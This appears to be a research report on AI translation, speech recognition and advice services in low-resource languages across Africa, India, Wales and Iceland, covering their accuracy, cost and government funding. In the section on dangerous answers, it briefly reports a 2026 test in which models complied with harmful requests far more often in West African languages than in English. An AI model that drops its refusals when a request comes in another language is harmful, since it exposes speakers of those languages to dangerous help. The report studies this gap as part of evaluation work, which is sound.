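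*Assessing the potential utility of large language models* (Menon, Shimelash and colleagues, 2025) describes a field study, begun in July 2025, that comes closer to real use. The researchers plan to record 800 real consultations, translate them into English with AI and have GPT-4 decide whether each patient should go to a health centre. The health workers do not see GPT-4's advice, so its mistakes cannot harm anyone. A panel of doctors judges the decisions, but for the main result it sees only the transcript. If the transcript reads "no fever" when the mother said her child had one, GPT-4 and the panel may both conclude that the child can stay at home. The study would then count GPT-4 as right and a health worker who heard the mother and referred the child as wrong. The researchers also plan to compare the decisions with what happened to patients over the following two weeks, which should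 expose some of these cases.

### The price of checking every answer

Rwanda has about 60,000 community health workers. Rutunda and colleagues estimate that if each asked one question every working day, expert checks would cost over $13 million a year, even at a tenth of what the researchers paid their evaluators. A model's answer costs less than half a cent.

Software could do the checking for less, but so far it does it poorly. Williams and colleagues had five models grade the Rwandan answers and compared their grades with the doctors'. The best, Claude Opus 4.1, matched the doctors on four of the eleven criteria. Gemini 2.5 Pro was too lenient and GPT-5 too harsh. None of the models detected demographic bias in answers where some of the doctors had seen it. Four of the five agreed less with the doctors in Kinyarwanda than in English. At about 12 cents an answer, Claude could check the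 answers to every question from the 60,000 health workers for about $1.8 million a year, but it would be less reliable in Kinyarwanda, the language most of them use.

### Speech recognition for African voices

A caller might try to avoid these problems by speaking English. Ashungafac, Sanni and colleagues (2025), in *AfriSpeech-MultiBench*, tested speech recognition systems on 79 hours of recordings, mostly of English with African accents. These are some of the word error rates:

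| System | Audiobooks | African speakers reading aloud | Simulated Nigerian consultations | African names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Parakeet 0.6B | 1.7% | 30.2% | 29.4% | 65.6% |
| OpenAI Whisper large-v3 | 2.0% | 26.5% | 31.8% | 73.1% |
| Google Gemini 2.5 Flash | not given | 26.5% | 27.3% | 67.4% |
| Microsoft Azure | not given | 28.4% | 29.2% | 67.2% |
| Intron Sahara V2 | not given | 11.8% | 18.1% | 12.4% |

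A clinic that relied on Whisper would get nearly a third of the words in a consultation wrong, along with most patients' names. Whisper's error rate also varied with accent within Africa, at 16.7% for Kenyan speakers and 26.5% for Nigerians.

All five researchers work for Intron, the company that makes Sahara, and Intron also assembled many of the recordings. Sahara may have an advantage on this test that it would not have in a clinic. Sahara V2's published error rates for Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda, Uganda and South Africa match its rates for five kinds of recording, in the same order, so someone must have copied them into the wrong table. The other systems' results are easier to trust because Intron has released most of the recordings, and anyone can rerun the tests.

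The most recent results for Swahili, Kikuyu and Kinyarwanda come from Gooey.AI's *Low-Resource Language Evaluations*. In December 2025, the company tested combinations of speech recognisers and language models on recorded questions. African developers, including Jacaranda and Digital Umuganda, had fine-tuned the recognisers on local speech. The company claims 85–96% accuracy and answers within 4 to 10 seconds, and says newer models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 often understand the three languages without translation.

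Those percentages measure whether the final answer matched an expert's, so they include the errors from every step. If errors were independent, a three-step chain would need about 95% accuracy at each step to reach 85% overall. That would be a large improvement on the 2024 pipelines. But Gooey.AI sells the platform it was testing, and GPT-5.1 did the scoring. GPT-5.1 had an expert's answer to compare against, which is easier than judging medical advice unaided, as the models in the Rwandan follow-up did. A bilingual clinician should still recheck a sample.

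Scores were much lower for Nigerian languages in the company's 2026 tests of health questions. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best combination scored 0.71 in Hausa, 0.59 in Nigerian Fulfulde and 0.55 in Igbo, and took around 15 to 23 seconds to answer. The questions differed from those in the December test, so the scores are not strictly comparable, but a health ministry in Nigeria should not assume the Kenyan results apply to it.

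Field recordings are even harder to transcribe. A project in Tanzania recorded farmers' opinions of new crop varieties. Its researchers had to fine-tune Whisper on more than 5,000 such recordings to improve the model's Swahili transcription, according to the Alliance of Bioversity International and CIAT's *Farmers speak, NDIZI listens*.

### Dangerous answers or no answers

AI tools for health, farming and education give inconsistent and sometimes dangerous answers to questions in low-resource languages, according to the World Bank report *Generative AI Foundations*, cited in Olofsson's *The Multilingual AI Gap Is Not Closing. It Is Being Rebranded* (2026). Olofsson, who works on AI policy at the United Nations, also describes a 2026 test in which models complied with harmful requests much more often in West African languages than in English, in some cases refusing less than half as often.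 The test did not cover ordinary questions about health or farming, but it shows that safety training in English does not fully carry over to other languages. Olofsson argues that governments should treat accuracy in each language as a safety requirement, and that speakers should have a say in how others collect and use their language data.

Supporters of the advice services compare them with what people had before. Alex Maere, a Malawian farmer, lost most of his harvest and much of his soil to a cyclone in 2023. Ulangizi suggested that he grow potatoes, and he told The Star that he sold more than $800 worth and paid his children's school fees. His success shows only what good advice can be worth. In the same article, Daniel Mvalo, a Malawian technology specialist, warns that a farmer could lose his crop if a chatbot misidentifies a disease, and that many farmers would never use the chatbot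 again after a single failure.

The World Bank's finding and the shortage of advisers can both be true. Olofsson does not report how often the answers were dangerous, and a service could be worth having even if some were. But "no other adviser" overstates the case for the services described here. Before Ulangizi, the charity's agents took hard questions to government officers, which could take days and require travel. Rwandan health workers have national rules for common illnesses, and Kenyan mothers can attend a clinic. AI mostly replaces slow or limited advice, so how it compares depends on the question. A three-day wait might do harm when a farmer needs to identify a spreading pest, but not when the farmer is choosing next season's crop.

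A wrong pesticide dose is more dangerous than a wrong answer about which crop to plant. PROMPTS, a maternal health messaging service in Kenya, already separates questions by risk and sends urgent ones to nurses. An AI farm adviser could similarly answer general questions itself and pass those about chemicals to a government officer, although Malawi has few such officers.

### From charities to ministries

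Charities still run the services, with varying government support. The Kenyan government has endorsed PROMPTS for national use, but Jacaranda still largely operates it. Mulago Foundation's *Jacaranda Health* puts the cost at about $2.50 per mother, of which Kenya's counties pay 10% and donors the rest. The Rockefeller Foundation's figure is 74 cents, so the two foundations are presumably counting different costs. Ghana's government has agreed to go further and cover costs such as help desk staff, which also matters for safety because the service needs nurses to answer urgent questions.

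Malawi's government has invested in Ulangizi, and its agriculture ministry supplies the advice, but Opportunity International runs the service. In Rwanda, the government's health agency is a partner in the field study and holds the recorded questions. By December 2024, the agency had given 1,500 health workers a smartphone app, but the app uses a fixed decision tree, not a language model. Lesotho's government is developing its own chatbot for farmers, according to *Lesotho Developing AI Chatbot to Advise Farmers* (Whitehead, 2026).

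The Gates Foundation pays for much of this work. It funded the Rwandan study and supported Gooey.AI's tests, and in January 2026 it announced a $50 million investment with OpenAI to bring AI tools to 1,000 clinics, according to The Borgen Project, an American anti-poverty group. A ministry that wants independent evidence before taking over a service may find that the same donor paid for both the service and its evaluation.

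In June 2026, the World Bank chose Malawi for a pilot project to train AI models in Chichewa, also with Gates Foundation money, according to Nation Online's *World Bank picks Malawi for first local language AI project* (2026). By then, Malawian farmers had been using Ulangizi to ask questions in Chichewa for more than two years.

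## India, Wales and Iceland: governments that fund language technology

India and Iceland have spent public money on AI in their languages, whereas Malawi is getting AI models in Chichewa because a donor is paying for them. Wales also has a plan for Welsh-language technology, but its strongest measure is a law that requires public bodies to treat Welsh no less favourably than English. AI has become better at Icelandic and Welsh in recent years, but it has also improved in languages whose governments spent little, so the improvement alone doesn't show that these policies worked.

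### One platform for 22 Indian languages

India's constitution lists 22 languages, from Hindi, with hundreds of millions of speakers, to Bodo, with fewer than two million. Few ministries could afford to build software for all of them, so the central government built a shared platform, Bhashini, which Prime Minister Narendra Modi launched in 2022. According to the Press Information Bureau, the government's press office, public services can use it to add translation, speech recognition, synthetic speech and document reading to their websites and apps.

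By February 2026, Bhashini handled speech in 22 languages and text in 36, and had completed more than 4 billion inferences (single runs of a model, for example to translate a passage). A month later, the state broadcaster's News On AIR (2026) reported more than 15 million inferences a day and over 500 government websites using the platform. Use seems to have grown quickly, since the average from the launch to February was about 3 million inferences a day. The number of people who benefit is harder to estimate, because one web page can require many inferences and the visitor may still read it in English.

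More than 70 research institutes have worked on Bhashini's models, and its published data includes 246 million pairs of matching sentences, according to a government answer to the Parliament of India. An equal split among the 22 languages would give each about 11 million pairs, more than eight times the Inuktitut collection from Nunavut's legislature, though Hindi surely has far more than Bodo. Construction World's *Bhashini Samudaye Onboards Over 10,000 Contributors* reports that the platform has also signed up over 10,000 people to create and label data.

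None of these figures measures how often a translation is right, and the quality seems to need improvement. The government has invited universities to bid for research that would make translation between particular languages more accurate and fluent, according to Outlook Business' *Govt to Increase Adoption of Bhashini, Seeks Bids from Colleges and Universities*. Although hundreds of millions of sentence pairs already existed by November 2025, Mahadik (2025), in *India’s AI future tied to language data*, blamed slow progress in Indian-language AI that month on a lack of high-quality training data.

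Bhashini's live transcription tool has served more than 100 official sessions, including an international AI summit. Summit speakers have good microphones and usually speak formally, so this is weak evidence of how the tool would handle a farmer phoning from a field. An office deciding whether to rely on the tool would learn much more from error rates for each language, measured on real calls to public services.

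### Witness evidence in Malayalam

The High Court of Kerala, a southern state where most people speak Malayalam, did not let individual courts choose their own tool. In 2024 a man convicted of murder asked the court for legible copies of the witness statements from his trial. According to the legal news site Verdictum, the judge ruled that people in the man's position may have readable copies if they already exist, and said it was high time that trial courts had modern technology, including AI.

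Until then, judges wrote down the evidence themselves or had a typist do it (Bar and Bench, *Kerala High Court mandates all courts in State to adopt AI tool*). A shortage of stenographers caused delays (Moneylife, *Kerala Becomes 1st State To Make AI-based Witness Recording Mandatory*). In February 2025 the High Court began a trial of Adalat AI, an Indian start-up's speech recognition tool, in four courts in Ernakulam district. One of them hears cases of sexual violence against women and children (Onmanorama, 2025). In late September the High Court ordered all trial courts in the state to use the tool for witness evidence from 1 November.

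The order allows exceptions, since it requires courts to record evidence "primarily" with Adalat AI. Judges may use another platform only if the High Court has vetted it, according to Global Voices' *When the judge meets the algorithm* (2025). This rule is sensible because a judge whose transcript keeps failing might otherwise turn to a free phone app, as Canadian public servants turned to Google Translate, and send a rape victim's evidence to a server the court knows nothing about.

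Reports of the order describe the pilot as successful, which could mean faster hearings, accurate transcripts, or both. Accuracy matters more in court than in most public services. In Malayalam, *kandu* means "saw" and *kandilla* means "did not see", so one wrong ending can reverse what a witness said. In serious criminal trials, Indian courts must read the record back to the witness and correct it if necessary. That is a better check than a social worker skimming a note after a visit, provided the court does not rush it.

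The pilot courts were also all in one district of central Kerala. People in the north of the state speak noticeably different Malayalam, and a tool that works well in Ernakulam may make more mistakes there. The High Court could find out by having stenographers transcribe a sample of recordings from every district and comparing their transcripts with the tool's. To judge whether the tool is an improvement, it would also need a sample of the old handwritten records, some of which nobody could read.

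The High Court launched a Malayalam glossary of 6,375 legal terms on the day the order took effect, according to Onmanorama's *Kerala HC launches Malayalam legal glossary, voice-to-text platform to record witness statements* (2025). The glossary is for people, but a developer could also use it to teach software the courts' vocabulary.

Bhashini also offers speech recognition, presumably including Malayalam, but the court chose a start-up's product. Public money may still have contributed to that product, because start-ups can build on Bhashini's open models and data.

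### What Welsh law rules out

A 2011 law gave Welsh official status in Wales. More than 130 organisations must now follow detailed standards on matters such as services, policy-making and record keeping. The Welsh Language Commissioner's *Artificial Intelligence and the Welsh language* (2025) explains how the regulator will apply these duties to AI.

Several common uses of AI are likely to break the standards, including chatbots or automated phone lines that work only in English and machine translation of official documents without human review. Canada takes a less strict approach to review with GCtranslate. Some of the commissioner's examples have little to do with how well a model writes Welsh. Software that sorts job applications may be biased against Welsh speakers because it learned from old data, and a system that stores records without noting the language used may also break the standards.

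The policy contains some of the most direct evidence that poor language coverage delays the use of AI. In seminars the commissioner held in 2024, organisations said they could not use AI in some situations because the technology did not support Welsh and they risked breaking their duties. The commissioner does not identify the organisations or the tools, and an organisation talking to its regulator has a reason to stress how carefully it follows the rules. But their explanation fits the law, which does not let them launch a chatbot in English and promise Welsh later, so they have to wait or find one that works in both.

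If a service is delayed until it works in Welsh, English speakers, who make up most of the population, go without something that would have worked for them. Almost all adult Welsh speakers also speak English, so they could use an English-only chatbot, whereas a Somali patient may be unable to read untranslated instructions. The law exists to keep Welsh in everyday use. Organisations at the seminars worried most about education. If AI helps pupils in English-medium schools more than those in Welsh-medium schools, parents have another reason to choose an English-medium school.

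The commissioner says that many models already handle Welsh to a high standard but that providers restrict it, deliberately or by default. Some chatbots on WhatsApp, for example, begin answering in Welsh and then display a message that the language is not supported. A public body cannot fix a lack of training data by itself, but it can require a supplier to enable Welsh and then test the result. The policy encourages such tests before any launch.

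Captions and transcripts in Microsoft Teams meetings improved after they incorporated Welsh data, but users have to set each meeting to either Welsh or English. A council meeting in Wales may switch between the two several times in a few minutes. To improve such tools, the commissioner encourages public bodies to share their texts as training data where this is legal and ethical. Bodies that already publish everything in both languages would have matching texts to offer, though far fewer than the Canadian government has.

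By mid-2025 the commissioner knew of few organisations using AI to provide services in Welsh, and had little evidence of inappropriate use. The law may have been making organisations cautious, or they may have barely started using AI. The commissioner has promised periodic audits, which should help to show which explanation is right if they also record the tools that organisations considered and rejected.

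### Two billion krónur for Icelandic

About 350,000 people speak Icelandic, too few for most software companies to support the language. From 2018 to 2022, Iceland's government spent 1,713 million krónur directly on language technology and about 542 million through a research fund, according to the Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs' *Language Technology Programme for Icelandic 2024-2026* (2024). The total is roughly €16 million, or €40 per inhabitant.

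Universities, companies and institutes used the money to build text collections, speech recognition, synthetic voices, a grammar checker and a translator between Icelandic and English. They published nearly everything under open licences, so anyone could use it for free. Volunteers recorded thousands of hours of speech through a website. *The Icelandic Approach* (2024), from Iceland's Ministry of Culture and Business Affairs, also describes a compromise with the Writers' Union, whose members feared that AI would copy their books. The programme cuts manuscripts into fragments of about 500 words, shuffles them and leaves out the authors' names, so that a model can learn from literary Icelandic without being able to reproduce a whole novel.

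According to the ministry's review of the programme, a planned fund to help companies put the technology into their products "never materialised", and consumer businesses barely took part. One employee ran the programme, and nobody was clearly responsible for promoting the results. The quality of the tools was also hard to measure because there was no solid test data.

*The Icelandic Approach*, which the same ministry published six months later to recommend its methods to other countries, says that it did set up a fund that paid half of companies' development costs. The fund may have started between the two publications, since the review proposed grants on similar terms. If it did not, the review is the more reliable account, because it was written to correct the programme's mistakes and inventing one would not have served that purpose.

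For 2024 to 2026, the review proposed at least 285 million krónur a year, compared with average direct spending of 343 million previously. Of the proposed amount, 60 million would help organisations adopt the tools, particularly in health and education. The government was to lead by using them in its own services.

### Forty volunteers and four billion words

Icelanders use phones, browsers and chatbots made abroad, so a good Icelandic speech recogniser is of little use to them if Apple or Google doesn't include it in its products. In May 2022 Iceland's president and culture minister led a delegation to American technology companies to offer them the programme's data. Microsoft had released two Icelandic voices and a speech recogniser that spring, and one of its team leaders confirmed that the company had used data from the programme.

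The visit also led to a partnership between OpenAI and the Icelandic company Miðeind. OpenAI's *Government of Iceland* describes how Miðeind assembled 40 volunteers to train GPT-4 by reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model wrote four answers to a prompt, and a volunteer chose the best one and corrected it. OpenAI then trained the model further on the corrected answers. Miðeind had earlier tried to fine-tune GPT-3 on 300,000 Icelandic examples, with disappointing results. OpenAI says the newer method works with as few as 100 examples.

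The comparison overstates the method's effect, because the volunteers were refining skills GPT-4 already had. Before they began, it was much better at Icelandic than earlier models. When asked for Donald Duck's Icelandic name, GPT-3 answered with the made-up "Donaldi the Fool", while GPT-4 correctly answered Andrés Önd. But GPT-4 still made grammar and spelling mistakes after the first round of training.

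By September 2024, Iceland had supplied OpenAI with over 4 billion words of good Icelandic text, which the ministry says the company had used in every model since GPT-4 Turbo. For comparison, Canada's GCtranslate was trained on 8 billion words of official text. Iceland also supplied benchmarks, which few languages of this size have had, so OpenAI could check whether a new version had become better or worse at Icelandic.

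### How well models know Icelandic

Miðeind runs a public ranking of language models on six Icelandic tasks. In mid-2025, Miðeind's *Icelandic LLM leaderboard* gave these scores out of 100 to the best model and to two open-weight models:

| Task | Best model | A DeepSeek model | A Llama 3.3 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common-sense reasoning | 92.8 | 75.9 | 68.7 |
| Spotting sentences with grammatical errors | 71.5 | 57.0 | 52.5 |
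| Inflecting adjectives and nouns | 90.8 | 77.3 | 48.2 |
| Reading comprehension | 93.9 | 87.9 | 86.0 |
| Science questions | 93.9 | 79.7 | 74.7 |
| Icelandic culture and history | 52.7 | 27.2 | 21.7 |
| Average | 82.6 | 67.5 | 58.6 |

The best model did very well at reading Icelandic but much worse on questions about Iceland. On the grammar task, where guessing should score about 50, it scored 71.5, and the Llama model did little better than chance. A school could reasonably have used the best model to summarise a text in Icelandic, but not to mark pupils' grammar or answer questions about Icelandic history without checking the results.

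These tasks vary in quality. For *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?*, Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues (2026) had three specialists in Icelandic check samples from 12 benchmarks. The common-sense task, which people had translated and adapted, had no severely flawed questions in its sample. Only 55% of the sampled machine-translated science questions were free of errors. One question in the reading task offers *kalkúnn*, the bird, where the right answer is the country Turkey. The worst benchmark, which Miðeind does not use, was machine-translated from an English test and had no valid questions in a sample of 250. The specialists did not always agree, but the results are clear enough that a government should pay people to write its tests.

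Miðeind itself also builds on the global models. *Miðeind at WMT25 General Machine Translation Task and Terminology Translation Task* (Ingólfsdóttir, Jónsson and colleagues, 2025) describes the company's translation system, Erlendur, which uses a large language model in several stages, with extra steps for translating English into Icelandic. The company added these steps because current models still have problems with translation quality and grammar.

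Safety tests are further behind. Microsoft is paying for Icelandic versions of three benchmarks that check whether a model refuses harmful requests, and the University of Iceland will publish the results for all major models.

### From tools to classrooms and ministries

Use in public services came later. From October 2025 to April 2026, Iceland gave about 300 primary and lower secondary teachers (5% of those at that level) access to Gemini and about 260 upper secondary teachers (14%) access to Claude, according to *Iceland's AI Pilot in Education* by ETUCE, the European federation of teachers' unions. The pilot let teachers try the tools for planning lessons and adapting them to pupils' needs (Euronews, 2025). The education directorate stresses that it is only an evaluation.

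Neither chatbot comes from OpenAI, the company Iceland worked with most closely. This may be an advantage of open licences, since Google and Anthropic could use the same Icelandic texts without a special agreement. It also means a successful pilot would not prove that the OpenAI partnership had been worthwhile.

Iceland's government is still working out how to use AI in its own offices. In September 2026 it published a plan for AI in healthcare, under which the software may support a clinician's judgement but never replace it (Iceland Review, *Iceland Publishes Roadmap for Safe Use of AI in Healthcare*, 2026). In October an expert group made 69 proposals on subjects including schools, language technology and the use of AI by public bodies (Iceland Review, *Iceland AI Report Sets Out 69 Proposals for Schools, Language and Government*, 2026). Two and a half years earlier, the ministry's review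 had called for the government to lead by example. Good coverage of Icelandic evidently removed one obstacle, but the review also criticised ministries' lack of a clear mandate to adopt the technology, which better software could not provide.

### Funding or better models everywhere

The Icelandic review cites GPT-4's progress as proof of the importance of investing in data. The investment may have helped, but translation benchmarks show that the gap between well-covered and poorly covered languages has narrowed in general. Icelandic also started with far more web text than most languages of its size. In the RWS researchers' translation test, Maltese was the main language to score well above its share of the web. If Iceland's programme had had a similar effect, Icelandic should have stood out too.

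The study's oldest models date from May 2024, after OpenAI had begun to use the Icelandic data, so it has no earlier baseline. A better study would run the same test in several languages on models from 2021 onwards. Suppose that Icelandic rose from 50 to 80 on such a test while similar languages without a programme rose from 45 to 65. General progress would account for about 20 points of Icelandic's gain, leaving 10 that Iceland's efforts could explain.

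It is difficult to choose languages to compare with Icelandic. Faroese is its closest relative and has far fewer speakers, but a model trained on more Icelandic probably improves in Faroese as well, which would make the programme look less effective than it was. Irish is less closely related, and since May 2026 it has also had a public ranking of AI models. *Irish-language AI leaderboard adds four new models, including Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), an announcement by Údarás na Gaeltachta, the development agency for Irish-speaking areas, lists Gemini models in the top three places and GPT-5 in sixth. If Gemini also beat OpenAI's models on a comparable test in Icelandic, the companies' general training would probably matter more than which company signed an agreement with which government. But Irish is also a supported language, with public funding and official status in the EU.

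Developers could measure how much the Icelandic text helps by training two copies of a model, one with the text and one without it, and testing both in Icelandic. This is expensive for the largest models, but a university could do it with a small open-weight one. Iceland may soon be in a good position to try, because the University of Iceland is a partner in a 1.4-billion-króna project to expand the country's AI infrastructure. The project includes better datasets and research into how well models handle Icelandic.

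India could run a simpler test by putting the same sentences through Bhashini and the best commercial models in each of its languages. If a commercial model were much better in Marathi, for example, as GPT-4o was than a local translator in Rwanda, government websites would benefit from switching to it. India might still prefer its own platform to keep data in the country.

Comparing Welsh and English councils could help show whether Wales's language law delays their use of AI. English councils have similar duties in social care and buy from the same suppliers, but don't have to offer services in Welsh. If Welsh councils adopted AI transcription later than English councils of similar size and budget, and the delay shrank once a tool could handle Welsh, the language law would be the most likely reason.
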